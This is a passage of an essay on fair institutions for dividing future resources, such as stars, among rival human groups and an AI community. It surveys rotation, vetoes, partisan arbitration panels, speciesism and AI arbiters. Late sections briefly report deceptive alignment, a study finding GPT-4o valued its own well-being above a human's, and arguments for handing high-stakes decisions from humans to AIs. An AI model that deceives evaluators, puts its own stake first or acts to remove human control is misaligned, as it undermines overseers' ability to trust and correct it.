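McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, tested a similar situation on 72 students in Los Angeles. Pairs competed for 100 points a round, and each student paid 30 points a round to stay in the contest. If both chose to split the prize, each made 20 points in every round. If either chose to fight, a virtual coin toss picked the winner, who made 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that.

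| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

In most repeated-game experiments, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again, but here they fought more. Tingley found the same pattern in a separate bargaining experiment.

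The result is less alarming than it looks, because fighting earned more points on average in both of the longer versions. Splitting would always have earned more if a fight hadn't freed both players from losing 30 points in every later round. The students also hadn't promised each other anything. But A and C would face a similar burden if each had to keep a fleet ready in case the other broke the rota, and each might prefer one war to guarding against the other for ever.

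### Who goes first?

When each holder of power can undo what the previous one did, the order of turns hardly matters to patient groups. Suppose A and C alternate, each taking the whole prize on its turn and then handing over power on time. With a discount factor of δ, whoever goes first gets 1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …, or 1 ÷ (1 + δ) of the total value. That is 53% when δ is 0.9 and 50.3% when δ is 0.99. But if the first holder can take everything for ever, it gets 100% whatever δ is, and the other group gets nothing.

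The groups would then argue about who goes first instead of how to treat each other. Fearon (1998) describes a milder version of this problem in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. States have to agree on the terms of a deal before they can enforce it. If they expect the deal to last, they have more reason to keep it, but also more reason to hold out for better terms. When the first turn in a rota is decisive, every group has a reason to hold out for it, and the group that gets it has no reason to keep the deal. Drawing lots for the first turn would end the argument, but chance would then determine which group decides the whole future.

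Rotation could even be worse for B than a single permanent ruler. Suppose there are ten groups and only one of them would exclude B for ever. If the council draws one group at random to rule permanently, B faces a 10% risk. If all ten take turns, the hostile group is certain to get a turn. Even if each turn carried only a 1% risk of exclusion, B would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred turns. Rotation limits the damage any one group can do in ordinary politics because a later group can repeal a bad law, but no later group can reverse a permanent exclusion, so the most extreme group on the rota may decide for everyone.

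### Forbidding irreversible steps

The most direct fix is to let each holder govern but forbid it from doing anything that later holders can't undo. A could set taxes and lease out stars during its ten years, but it could not destroy B's records, launch settlement ships that nobody can recall, or change the order of turns.

This assumes that someone can recognise an irreversible step in time and is strong enough to stop the holder from taking it. Every group will try to control a permanent guard, and if the guard rotates too, the original problem returns. Forethought similarly argues that no world police force has been feasible because an enforcer powerful enough to do the job is also the most valuable thing to capture. It thinks AI systems that the rivals designed together might in principle resist capture, but nobody has tested such a system.

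The burden of waiting would also fall unequally. Settling a star is often harder to reverse than leaving it empty, so a strict rule would keep many stars empty. C, which wants as many minds as possible, would lose the most. B might also complain, because founding a closed settlement is fairly irreversible for the children who grow up in it.

### Requiring several holders to agree

The council could require several successive holders to approve any permanent exclusion. The American rule that a congressional pay rise must wait for an election works a little like this, but Vermeule doubts that it restrains Congress much. Most members win re-election, and they can time a rise for when their seats are safe. Requiring successive approvals protects people only if the later holders are different from the earlier ones.

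Suppose excluding B requires approval from four holders in a row, and each independently has an even chance of approving. A particular run of four would exclude B only about 6% of the time. But if the rota contains only A and C, and both dislike B, four approvals are no harder to get than one. Giving B a turn in every cycle of four would let it block its own exclusion, but any cruel group on the rota could block its own exclusion too.

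B's opponents also need to succeed only once, however many times they fail. If each turn is equally likely to go to a supporter or an opponent of exclusion, there is about a 97% chance that supporters will get four turns in a row at some point in a hundred turns. The council would have to limit how often anyone could reopen the question, for example by requiring a long wait after each failed attempt.

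This repair assumes that the first holder can't go ahead without the other three. Four ten-year turns also mean a delay of up to forty years, which is very little compared with the long-term future but most of a working life for someone who wants to leave B's settlements. Requiring more agreement isn't always better, either. *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000) models parties whose strength rises and falls, and in that model supermajority rules meant to restrain whoever is in power can lead to less compromise.

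### Setting an expiry date

An expiry date could make a decision temporary, but its effect depends largely on what expires. If B's exclusion ends after thirty years unless the council renews it, a council too divided or distracted to renew it will let B back in. If B's share of the stars expires on the same terms, the same council will leave B with nothing.

Someone also has to enforce the exclusion's expiry date. If C has spent thirty years building on B's stars, it will be reluctant to move, and the council may decide that evicting billions of digital minds is worse than breaking its promise to B. The expiry date is therefore much more useful if the stars stay empty until then, which again hurts C the most.

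Agreements with an expiry date have the tennis players' problem too. If A and C know that their deal ends in year 20, neither has much to lose by cheating that year. Each then expects the other to cheat in year 20 whatever happens, so good behaviour in year 19 brings no reward, and the same reasoning can remove the incentive to cooperate in every earlier year. The deal could also collapse if the parties race for power before it expires, as Forethought fears.

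The council could reduce this risk by making the last year unpredictable. If the deal had a 5% chance of ending each year, it would still last twenty years on average, but every year would probably be followed by another in which to punish cheating. But people might be less willing to build anything durable if they could lose their claim to it at any time.

### Breaking the decision into small steps

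The council could also distribute a hundred stars one at a time. A group that grabbed one would gain little and could lose its share of the rest, as in the version of the model where groups do better by sharing if δ is at least one half. A group could grab the last star without fear of punishment, but it would take only one star instead of a hundred.

The matched growth that Forethought suggests for two great powers applies this idea. Each would retaliate if the other grew too fast or tried to grab more than its share. The scheme has three conditions:

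1. Each side can observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough.
2. Growth is balanced so that no single act of cheating can be decisive.
3. Both sides are patient enough to value future cooperation over a one-time gain.

The main precedents are the American-Soviet nuclear arms control treaties, which relied on satellites and on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences against missiles, so that each side stayed vulnerable to retaliation and had less to gain by cheating.

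How well this works depends on how fast a cheat can pull ahead. Suppose A and C have equal fleets and agree to grow them by 10% a year, and either side can win outright once its fleet is twice as large as the other's. If A secretly grows its fleet by 20% a year, it needs eight years to reach that point, so C has several chances to notice. If advanced AI lets A double its fleet every year, A needs less than two years. Forethought concedes that a side might be able to develop the decisive technology in secret, in which case the first two conditions would fail together. The third would not help then, because patience makes a permanent seizure more attractive.

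Small steps are also dangerous when each one makes the winner stronger. In Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and the state with more territory is more likely to win a war. The two settle into a rough balance if extra territory adds only a little to a state's chances, but if it adds a lot, the weaker state gives way bit by bit until it has almost or entirely disappeared. It never fights, because each concession is no worse for it than a war. Fearon assumes that both sides know the odds exactly, but real states that misjudged them might well fight.

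This kind of gradual pressure is called salami tactics. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off larger and larger parts of their own party, like slices of salami. The strategist Thomas Schelling later described Cold War rivals who began an intrusion "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and slowly increased it. The council could do the same to B by restricting first its recruiting, then its ships and then its schools. Later holders could reverse any one of these measures, but together they might leave B with too few members to recover.

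The council could guard against this by judging each new restriction together with all the earlier ones, and by guaranteeing B a minimum number of stars and the right to recruit. But B could not enforce the guarantee itself. If A and C have a hundred ships each and B has two, B keeps its 1% share as the fleets grow in proportion, but it never has enough ships to retaliate. B would be safe only if A and C would each punish the other for cheating it. They might do so if each thought that a rival who cheated B would cheat them next.

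## Panels made up of opposing parties

A and C have less reason to protect B in a one-time vote. But the council might be able to use their distrust of each other. If it can't find judges without a stake, it could set up a balanced panel, which draws its members from the opposing parties so that their biases offset one another.

### How rivals can act like fair judges

Suppose A and C have to share 100 stars. A sorts the stars into two lots, and C picks one. A wants the best stars, but it will make the lots equally good because C would take the better one. Neither group cares about fairness, yet they divide the stars as a fair judge might have. Elster (2009), in *Mimicking impartiality*, examines how non-moral motives can imitate first-order impartiality, Barry's term for treating everyone alike.

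Madison built on a similar idea in *Federalist 51* (1788), where he wanted each branch of government to have both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. He called this a policy of "supplying, by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives". Gargarella (2012), in *Full Representation, Deliberation, and Impartiality*, treats the American founders' design as an answer to how a political system can reach impartial decisions.

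Schwartzberg (2025), in *The Impartial Jury and Democracy*, calls the result of seating opposing parties together "balanced partiality" and distinguishes it from disinterest, or freedom from bias. American law asks for disinterested jurors, but it also requires courts to draw them from a fair cross-section of the community. The cross-section requirement would seem unnecessary if every juror were disinterested, since any twelve people would do. Schwartzberg thinks the requirement makes more sense as a way to balance jurors' different sympathies.

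Institutions of this kind differ in how many neutral people sit between the opposed members:

| Institution | Opposed members | Neutral members | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical arbitration tribunal | One named by each side | One chair | Two of three |
| International Court of Justice | One judge from each state in the case | 13 to 15 | A majority |
| English mixed jury | Six locals and six foreigners | None | All twelve |
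| US Federal Election Commission | Up to three from each main party | Usually none | Four of six for major actions |

In arbitration, the two sides or their two arbitrators usually choose the chair together. At the International Court of Justice, a state may appoint an extra judge, called an ad hoc judge. These judges tend to favour the states that appointed them, but when both sides have appointed one, the two votes offset each other and leave the decision to the rest of the court. In England, from the Middle Ages until 1870, a foreigner on trial could usually ask for a mixed jury, which was half foreign, though the foreign jurors didn't have to come from his own country.

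### Do arbitrators favour the side that chose them?

As with judges appointed by states, records of past cases can't easily show whether an arbitrator sides with a party because it chose her or because she already agreed with it. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, therefore ran an experiment on professional arbitrators. Each read a short invented dispute and said how the parties should share the costs of the arbitration. Each was randomly assigned to read either that one of the parties had appointed her or that the appointment was blind, meaning she didn't know who had chosen her.

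Wolters Kluwer's blog post *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* describes an experiment with 266 participants. Those who thought a party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay. Blind appointments might remove this effect, but the parties would still pick sympathetic people. One reader of the post suspected that arbitrators would soon guess who had chosen them.

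The empirical researcher Susan Franck and her colleagues criticised the experiment because investors who win usually recover their costs, while states that win often don't. They also doubted that a half-hour survey resembles working on a real case for two or three years. A bigger limitation for the council is that the experiment tested individuals, so it can't show whether two arbitrators with opposite leanings produce a fair panel.

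Studies of real cases have mostly counted dissents in disputes between foreign investors and states. In *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg (2015) restated his earlier finding that every party-appointed arbitrator who wrote separately had been chosen by the losing side. *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality* (Rogers, 2023) compares this finding with a count by Puig. *Dissenting for career advancement* (Peinhardt and Miller, 2026) uses newer data on cases completed from 1993 to 2022.

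| Count | Unanimous cases | Whom the separate opinions favoured |
|---|---|---|
| van den Berg | 78% | Almost always the side that appointed the writer |
| Puig | About 84% | The appointing side in 65%, unclear in 35%, never the other side |
| Peinhardt and Miller | 86% | The appointing side in 70% of first dissents by investors' appointees and 76% of those by states' appointees |

The 100% figure is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. An arbitrator whose side has won could dissent against it only if she were harder on it than both of her colleagues. Since each side picks someone sympathetic, that should hardly ever happen, even if every arbitrator votes honestly. The first column is better evidence. It shows that in about four out of five cases, the arbitrator chosen by the losing side signed the decision against it. Rogers points out that if the worst suspicions were true, we might expect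 a dissent in every case. But some of those arbitrators may have accepted a loss for their side in return for lower damages.

### Should the parties stop choosing?

Jan Paulsson, a prominent arbitrator, argued in 2010 that letting each side name its own arbitrator is an "unprincipled tradition" that creates a moral hazard. He wanted the parties to choose every arbitrator jointly or leave the choice to a neutral body.

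One of his examples is the 1903 tribunal that settled the border between Alaska and Canada. The United States and Britain each appointed three members, with no neutral member. Rogers recounts that one of the Americans was the serving Secretary of War, another had publicly endorsed the American claim, and President Theodore Roosevelt apparently sent them private letters about the need to win. The English judge on the British side voted with the Americans on the main points, so the Americans won, and the two Canadians refused to sign the decision.

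Even respectable appointees can come under pressure. In a later case between a Canadian company and the United States, American officials chose a former federal judge as their arbitrator. Before appointing him, they told him that if they lost, "we could lose NAFTA", the North American trade agreement. The United States won, and he later said in public that he had felt the pressure.

Brower, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, defends party appointment by arguing that arbitration depends on its users seeing it as legitimate, and that choosing an arbitrator is important to that legitimacy. In a law firm's survey, 79% of respondents said party appointment gave a party more confidence in the process, but only 7% had a lot of confidence in institutions' ability to choose arbitrators well. Rogers finds this defence unattractive because it counts only the parties' confidence, not that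 of others the decision affects.

Another reply is that partisan arbitrators lose work because the other two arbitrators stop listening to them. The career data only partly support this. Peinhardt and Miller found that after a first dissent, an arbitrator's later appointments were 17 percentage points less likely to be as chair, but 11 points more likely to be as an investor's appointee and 28 points more likely to be as a state's. These are correlations, but they suggest that a reputation for taking sides makes arbitrators less likely to be chosen for the neutral role and more likely to be chosen by a party.

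Rogers defends party-appointed arbitrators on different grounds. Three colleagues who value courtesy and consensus may agree too quickly and overlook an obvious alternative. An arbitrator with a reason to look for holes in the majority's argument makes this less likely, much as a devil's advocate would. Rogers accepts that party-appointed arbitrators have biases, but says that everyone else on the panel has them too.

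This seems the most useful reply for B, whose appointee would know which of A's claims about closed settlements were false and would have strong reason to say so. Paulsson's alternative is attractive where a trusted neutral body exists, but the council doesn't have one, and B might distrust any body that A and C set up. South Africa raised a similar worry, that powerful countries would compete for the few seats on a proposed permanent court for investment disputes and control it.

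### When do opposed biases cancel?

Two biases cancel only if they point in opposite directions, are about equally strong and concern the same question. Suppose a fair judge would give 40 stars each to A and C and 20 to B, and that the panel averages its members' proposals.

| | Stars for A | Stars for C | Stars for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair division | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Proposal by A's judge | 60 | 35 | 5 |
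| Proposal by C's judge | 35 | 60 | 5 |
| Average of those two | 47.5 | 47.5 | 5 |
| Proposal by B's judge | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Average of all three | 40 | 40 | 20 |

A panel of A and C is balanced between A and C. But each judge gives B 15 stars too few, and nothing offsets that. When A sorted the stars into lots and C chose one, B did even worse and got no stars.

Adding a judge from B produces the fair division here only because she asks for 30 stars too many, which offsets the 30 that the other two judges together take away from B. If she honestly proposed 20, B would get 10, so averaging rewards exaggeration. If all three judges claimed every star for their own side, each group would get a third regardless of the merits.

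Real panels have the same gap. Investment tribunals balance investors against states, but Peinhardt and Miller cite research finding that nearly all the most prominent arbitrators are men from the Global North. A village beside a disputed mine appoints no arbitrator, though it may want something that neither the investor nor the state wants. In the Alaska case, Canada depended on Britain to defend its claim, and Britain probably cared more about friendship with the United States than about a Canadian port.

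The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, balances Democrats against Republicans. In 2014 the Green and Libertarian parties, among others, complained to it about the organisation that ran the presidential debates. The chairmen of the two main parties had founded that organisation, and it admitted only candidates with at least 15% support in polls. The commission dismissed the complaints. A court ordered the commission to reconsider, and it dismissed them again. The courts upheld the second dismissal, so the commissioners may well have been right. But the balance between the two main parties could not reassure the Greens, because both parties stood to gain from keeping other candidates out of the debates.

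Madison also addressed this problem in *Federalist 51*, where he argued that a large society contains so many groups that a majority will rarely unite to oppress a minority. With only three groups, any two are a majority. More groups would help B if they disagreed about closed settlements, but B would be no safer among ten groups that all disliked it than among two.

### Who gets a seat?

B therefore needs a judge of its own, and someone has to decide whether it gets one. The history of English juries shows how much it matters who decides. For centuries sheriffs picked the jurors, and litigants lobbied the sheriffs to put friends and relatives on the jury. Schwartzberg argues that complaints about partiality were aimed less at the jurors than at the sheriffs. Parliament introduced selection by lot in 1730 mainly to take the choice away from the sheriffs. If A and C decide who gets seats on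 the panel, they are in the same position as the sheriffs were.

The history of the mixed jury is more worrying for B. In 1530 Parliament ordered Roma people, whom it called Egyptians, to leave England. The same act denied them the half-foreign jury that other foreigners could claim, so they lost this protection when they needed it most.

B can have a seat on the panel before the council decides whether B has any place in the future. A and C might object that this would prejudge the question, but respondents in arbitration name an arbitrator even if they turn out to be entirely in the wrong. Giving a seat to a group that wanted to create minds to torture them would be distasteful, but under majority rule its judge could argue its case and be outvoted.

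States have often agreed to arbitration only if they could name a member of the tribunal. After the American Civil War, the United States claimed damages from Britain for supplying warships to the Confederacy. Each country named one member of a five-person tribunal, and Italy, Switzerland and Brazil named the others. The British member refused to sign the award of $15.5 million, but Britain paid it. One reason this went better than the Alaska case may be that three of the five members belonged to neither side. Britain was also powerful enough to refuse arbitration, so the United States had to offer terms Britain would accept, whereas B has much less bargaining power.

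The number of seats on each side also matters. If A and C count as separate parties, they get two appointees to B's one. The statute of the International Court of Justice counts several states with the same interest as one party when ad hoc judges are chosen. Under that rule, A and C would share one appointee in the case against B. The court settles any doubt about whether parties have the same interest, so the council would need someone other than A and C to do this.

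Even then, nobody on the panel would speak only for the children. B's founders would probably choose B's judge, and A's appointee would have her own reasons for wanting B to lose.

### Majority or unanimity?

Suppose the panel has one judge representing both A and C, one representing B, and a neutral chair. If the first two always vote for their own side, the chair decides every case under majority rule. If she is right 70% of the time, so is the panel. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of three independent judges, each right 70% of the time, would be right about 78% of the time.

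The partisans can still improve the verdict by telling the chair things she would have missed. A neutral colleague may also change how partisans behave. In *Peer pressure and discrimination*, Fernando and George (2024) studied international cricket matches, where two umpires make independent decisions in each other's presence. Umpires from the home country were less biased when their colleague came from neither team's country. The improvement was temporary, and monitors whom the umpires couldn't see had no such effect. Fernando and George attribute the improvement to social pressure. If the same is true of judges, a neutral chair in the room would do more for B than a reviewer who reads the file later.

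But the panel then needs a neutral person after all. Finding one chair is easier than finding a whole council, and letting both sides veto candidates would keep out obvious partisans. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy* shows that such vetoes can distort decisions. One possible reason is that arbitrators who want more work try to keep a balanced record, so they may rule for one side this year because they ruled for the other last year. A chair appointed for a single case would have less reason to do that. It would still be hard to find a chair with no view on whether parents may commit their children to a settlement for life, and the chair's view would probably decide the case.

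Unanimity removes the chair's casting vote, but it favours whatever happens when the panel can't agree. The Federal Election Commission requires four votes rather than unanimity, but the effect is similar when the two parties have three members each, because neither can act without a vote from the other. Congress wanted to stop either party from using the commission against the other. According to Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who left in 2017, the commission deadlocked on 2.9% of its substantive enforcement votes in 2006 and 30% in 2016. It can't open an investigation without four votes, so a deadlock helps the person accused and anyone who wants weak enforcement. The commission also can't act when it has fewer than four members, as happened in 2008, 2019 and 2025, so politicians can stop its work by leaving seats empty.

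Whether B can settle would depend on which decision must be unanimous. If B may settle unless all the judges agree to forbid it, B's own judge can protect it for ever. If B needs all the judges' permission to settle, the judge for A and C can keep it out for ever without a formal ban.

The council could require a unanimous panel for permanent exclusions but only a simple majority for temporary orders. B's judge could then block a permanent exclusion, and so could the judge for the group that wanted to torture minds. But a majority could still bar that group from every star for twenty years and renew the order whenever it expired. A and C could seek the same orders against B, and B would have to persuade the chair each time.

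## Humans judging AI values, and AI judging human ones

Every judge on these panels has been human, including the neutral chair. Suppose that M, a community of AI systems, asks the council for ten stars. M would cover them with computers that prove theorems, even if no one read the proofs. A's judge, B's judge and the chair are all human, and humans will share those stars if M doesn't get them. The groups could appoint an AI as chair, but then the chair might have a stake whenever M was a party.

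### Is loyalty to humanity a prejudice?

Williams doubted that anyone could live entirely from an impersonal standpoint, and he also defended taking humanity's side. He wrote in *The Human Prejudice* that if we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we do all we can to rescue them without asking anything else about them. Critics call this speciesism. Peter Singer argues in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that a bias towards our own species is similar in important respects to the biases behind racism and sexism.

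Williams's defence goes roughly like this:

1. There is no cosmic scale on which human beings, or anything else, are important. Things are important to someone.
2. People who favour humans therefore need only think that humans matter more to us, which is hardly surprising.
3. Critics who would go by rationality or self-awareness instead have no firmer ground, because those properties also matter only because we value them.
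4. Loyalty to one's species is therefore an ethical idea, like loyalty to one's people. It is open to criticism, but it isn't a confusion.

Moral realists will reject the first premise. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, for example, thinks suffering gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whatever they happen to value. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that if such independent reasons exist, one of them could be a reason to care about humanity. That is possible, but Savulescu can point to what is bad about pain, and it is harder to explain to anyone but other humans what is good about being human.

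Williams tested his view by imagining benevolent, reasonable aliens who run peaceful societies much better than we do. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they offer to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our customs. In a harsher version, they conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams thought that people who accept only universal principles might have to agree, since any reluctance could be one more self-serving prejudice, and that the only question left would be which side you are on.

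Singer replied, in a passage Grau quotes, that he would be on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever decide that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater misery. But if one did, he thought we should reject our tribal instinct and accept the verdict.

Singer's principle may be right, but it assumes the judge is fair. Real delegates would have only the word of the aliens, who would get the planet. The delegates could agree to accept a correct verdict against humanity and still refuse this one, for the same reason B won't take C's word about closed settlements.

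A different problem with Williams's defence is that too many parties can use it. He compared loyalty to the species with the loyalty of Basque separatists to the Basques. If A's delegates may refuse M for not being human, they have to explain why they may not refuse B for not being A. M could use the same defence out of loyalty to AI systems. Williams pointed out that no other creature on earth can answer back, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. If intelligent visitors arrived, he wrote, anyone who still thought that was the only question would have "seriously underestimated the problem". M can answer back, so on Williams's account the council should treat it as another party to the dispute.

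It is also unclear who counts as one of us. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of all people are made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects we wouldn't much mind, and infers that species can't matter to us. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and would cover both halves. On that view, human loyalty might extend to a digital copy of somebody's grandmother, and perhaps to many of C's minds, but probably not to M's theorem provers.

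### Could an AI's values deserve a share?

The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who worry about AI of treating AI systems as alien "others" and of wanting too much control over the values of the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

In a 2024 lecture, Carlsmith reconstructed the reasoning behind the worry. It holds that nature is indifferent to what we value, and that intelligent agents don't come to share values as they get smarter. An agent that began by caring only about paperclips could reflect for a long time and only refine its idea of what counts as a paperclip. Small differences in values also matter more as agents gain power. A libertarian and a utilitarian agree about many of today's choices, but they would want very different things if each could rearrange every atom in the universe.

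Carlsmith noted that the same reasoning applies between humans. Taken seriously enough, it gives you a reason to fear a superintelligent version of your own mother. So if the council excludes M merely because its values differ from human ones, A and C have a similar reason to exclude each other.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2018 which AIs would make good successors to humanity even if they didn't share its aims. He compared handing control to one of them with a gamble that has a 90% chance of producing an aligned AI, which does what people want, and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to be worth more than that. He guessed that unaligned AIs in general would be worth only about a quarter as much as an aligned one, but said more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%.

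Some people are happy to let AIs do whatever they like because they think of them as humanity's children. Christiano thought corporations were just as good a comparison, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. But he was also sympathetic to the golden rule argument that we would want aliens to give us a chance if our positions were reversed.

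Christiano warned against confusing whether an AI deserves moral concern with whether what it wants is good. M's computers might be able to suffer, in which case the council should not mistreat them. But that wouldn't entitle M to ten stars, just as a person's right not to be tortured doesn't entitle them to rule a country.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a forum post, suggests that people who see little value in such AIs are often picturing a paperclip maximiser or a mind with random desires. That complaint is fair, since systems that learn from human writing may turn out much less alien. But the fact that a system writes like a human is only weak evidence about what it would do with vast resources.

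The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom gave a different reason for sharing. They argued that digital minds could get far more well-being than people from the same resources, because they could need fewer resources to run, be faster and be easier to copy. They compared giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the split is 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. For most humans, it might also be nearly as good as humans getting everything, if digital minds made the economy so large that even 0.01% would make people rich. The argument helps C, but it helps M only if M's theorem provers feel something. It also depends on someone guaranteeing the humans' 0.01%.

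Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their values in response, rather than locking in present values or keeping humans in control. The podcast The Trajectory has a series on what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity. Carlsmith, one of its guests, preferred to describe a civilisation growing wiser, with AI among its tools, rather than a single entity that replaces us.

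A statement against uncontrolled superintelligence has more than 133,000 signatures, according to Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). B's founders might sign it for reasons of their own. They would see an AI that changes its values whenever it hears a good argument as an AI without faith, though such an AI is close to A's idea of a wise person.

### How people weigh artificial minds

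Surveys suggest that many people feel some moral concern for AI but would rather not have to. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported a ban on creating it. The figures total more than 100%, so some people must have supported both. Those positions are consistent, just as someone can think it wrong to mistreat a child and also wrong to have one in a war zone.

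Ali Ladak, Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis asked 1,163 participants how wrong it would be to harm imaginary AIs that varied in eleven features. A humanlike body made one of the largest differences, as did social behaviour such as recognising and expressing emotions. This supports another of Christiano's worries, that developers will be able to build AIs that are very good at winning sympathy whatever they are like inside, and it suggests that M could improve its chances before a human jury by giving its theorem provers humanlike bodies.

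These studies measured concern about harm, not whether people would let an AI's values shape the long-term future. A person could easily want to protect M from cruelty but refuse to give it any stars.

### Keeping danger apart from worth

The council could refuse M because M is dangerous or because it thinks M's aims are worthless. *Safe AI and moral AI* draws a similar distinction between AI that doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans and AI that follows appropriate ethical norms, and gives priority to avoiding large-scale harm when the two conflict. They can come apart in both directions:

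| Claimant | Is it dangerous? | Are its aims worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| M, if it keeps agreements and has no weapons | No | Doubtful, if nobody enjoys the theorems |
| An AI that would seize every star to make everyone happy | Yes | Largely |
| A human group with the same plan and the same fleet | Yes | Largely |
| An AI that wants to torture minds and has the ships to do it | Yes | No |

A judge with a stake in the outcome will be tempted to describe a dislike as a safety concern, because safety sounds impartial. A's delegates may find a galaxy of unread proofs depressing, and C's may want the computers for other minds, but both can say that M is a risk. If Carlsmith's reconstruction is right, that claim is true, since any powerful agent with different values may eventually want what the delegates have.

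The council therefore needs a narrower meaning of danger. M is dangerous if it is likely to hurt others, break agreements or take their shares. It isn't dangerous merely because it would use its own stars in a way that others find pointless. Four checks would make it harder to pass off one kind of reason as the other:

1. The delegates ask whether they would impose the same restriction on a human group with the same ships, the same record and the same secrecy.
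2. A separate panel assesses the danger. It sees evidence about M's abilities and conduct, and about its aims only where they help to predict its conduct.
3. Any star that the council refuses M for safety reasons stays empty.
4. The order expires, and it states what evidence would end it sooner.

The first check allows the delegates to treat M differently from a human group, since no human group can make a million copies of itself in a week. But it requires them to name the ability that worries them, and M can then offer to give it up or accept a limit on it.

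The fourth check may achieve less than intended. If M is much more capable than its inspectors, it may never convince them that it is safe, and they could keep renewing a twenty-year order for ever. That would be hard on an honest M, but later inspectors with better methods could still let it in. Christiano similarly said that he would prefer an aligned AI even to a successor that is probably good, because an aligned AI leaves people free to decide later.

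### The case for an AI arbiter

M's lawyers would probably ask for an AI judge. Forethought proposes one for bets like Ava and Ben's over a moral theory. The two would choose a model, perhaps one that doesn't exist yet, from a developer they both roughly trust. They would agree in advance on the wording of the question, when to ask it, and tests of the model's fairness, openness and rigour. The model would then assess the state of the debate, do its own reasoning and rule for Ava, Ben or neither.

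Forethought sees three possible advantages to using an AI model as a judge instead of a human. The model has no personal relationship with either side, people may be able to examine its biases more easily, and it may already have a reputation for answering many similar questions fairly.

The second advantage could be very large. Testers can have a model decide the same case twice with no memory of the first decision. Researchers can't do this with a human judge, which is why they had to study millions of Indian court cases. Suppose testers write 10,000 cases about communities that restrict leaving, each in a religious and a secular version that are otherwise identical. If the model bars 34% of the religious communities and 29% of the secular ones, it has a bias of 5 percentage points against the religious ones, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. B could run this test itself before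 agreeing to the arbiter, but it couldn't test a council of A's friends this way.

The test shows only how the model responds to invented cases, and B's real case may be unlike any of them. A model might also appear to share its developers' aims during evaluation but pursue different ones afterwards. Rost cites research on this possibility, known as deceptive alignment.

A good reputation is less useful for judging which values should survive than for settling ordinary disputes. If a model has settled thousands of arguments about unpaid invoices, people can compare its rulings with those of experienced judges, but nobody has a list of correct decisions about which values should survive.

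Somebody still has to choose the model and the question, and Forethought accepts that these choices will be negotiated. B's case could be put as "May a community prevent adults from leaving?" or as "May parents raise their children within a binding covenant?", and a model could well answer no to the first and yes to the second. Ava and Ben can each walk away if they dislike the wording, but B can't if A and C will decide the case without B.

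### What training passes on

An AI model has no relatives or investments to protect, but it learns its views from people who do. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, so it learns most about the opinions of people who write a lot, especially in English and online. They then train it to give better answers, which may involve showing it examples, paying people to choose between two answers, or having another model compare answers using a written list of principles. Each method favors answers that people at the company, or people it hired, think are good. Training can therefore lead a model to favor its developer's rules, even though the model has no financial interest in them.

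In 2023 Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models that developers had adjusted using human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. The views of some groups, including the elderly and the widowed, weren't close to any model's answers. Those models are now old, and developers have since worked on political balance. But balance between American liberals and conservatives wouldn't reassure B, for the same reason that a panel of Democrats and Republicans didn't reassure the Greens.

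Training can also pass on the human prejudice. Discovery Institute's *Peter Singer Decries AI “Speciesism”* (2025) mocks an article Singer co-wrote that criticises AI systems for speciesism. The commentary considers the whole idea of speciesism misanthropic. People on both sides of the dispute expect models to absorb a view about which beings matter. If developers reward a model for putting humans first, M may find an AI judge no more sympathetic than a human one.

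Some evidence suggests that AI models don't always favour humans. In a study reported in 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The choices were hypothetical, and models had to pick one of the two outcomes even if they had no view. Still, the result is a good reason to test an AI arbiter on cases like M's before assuming that it favours humans.

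### Do models favour their own writing?

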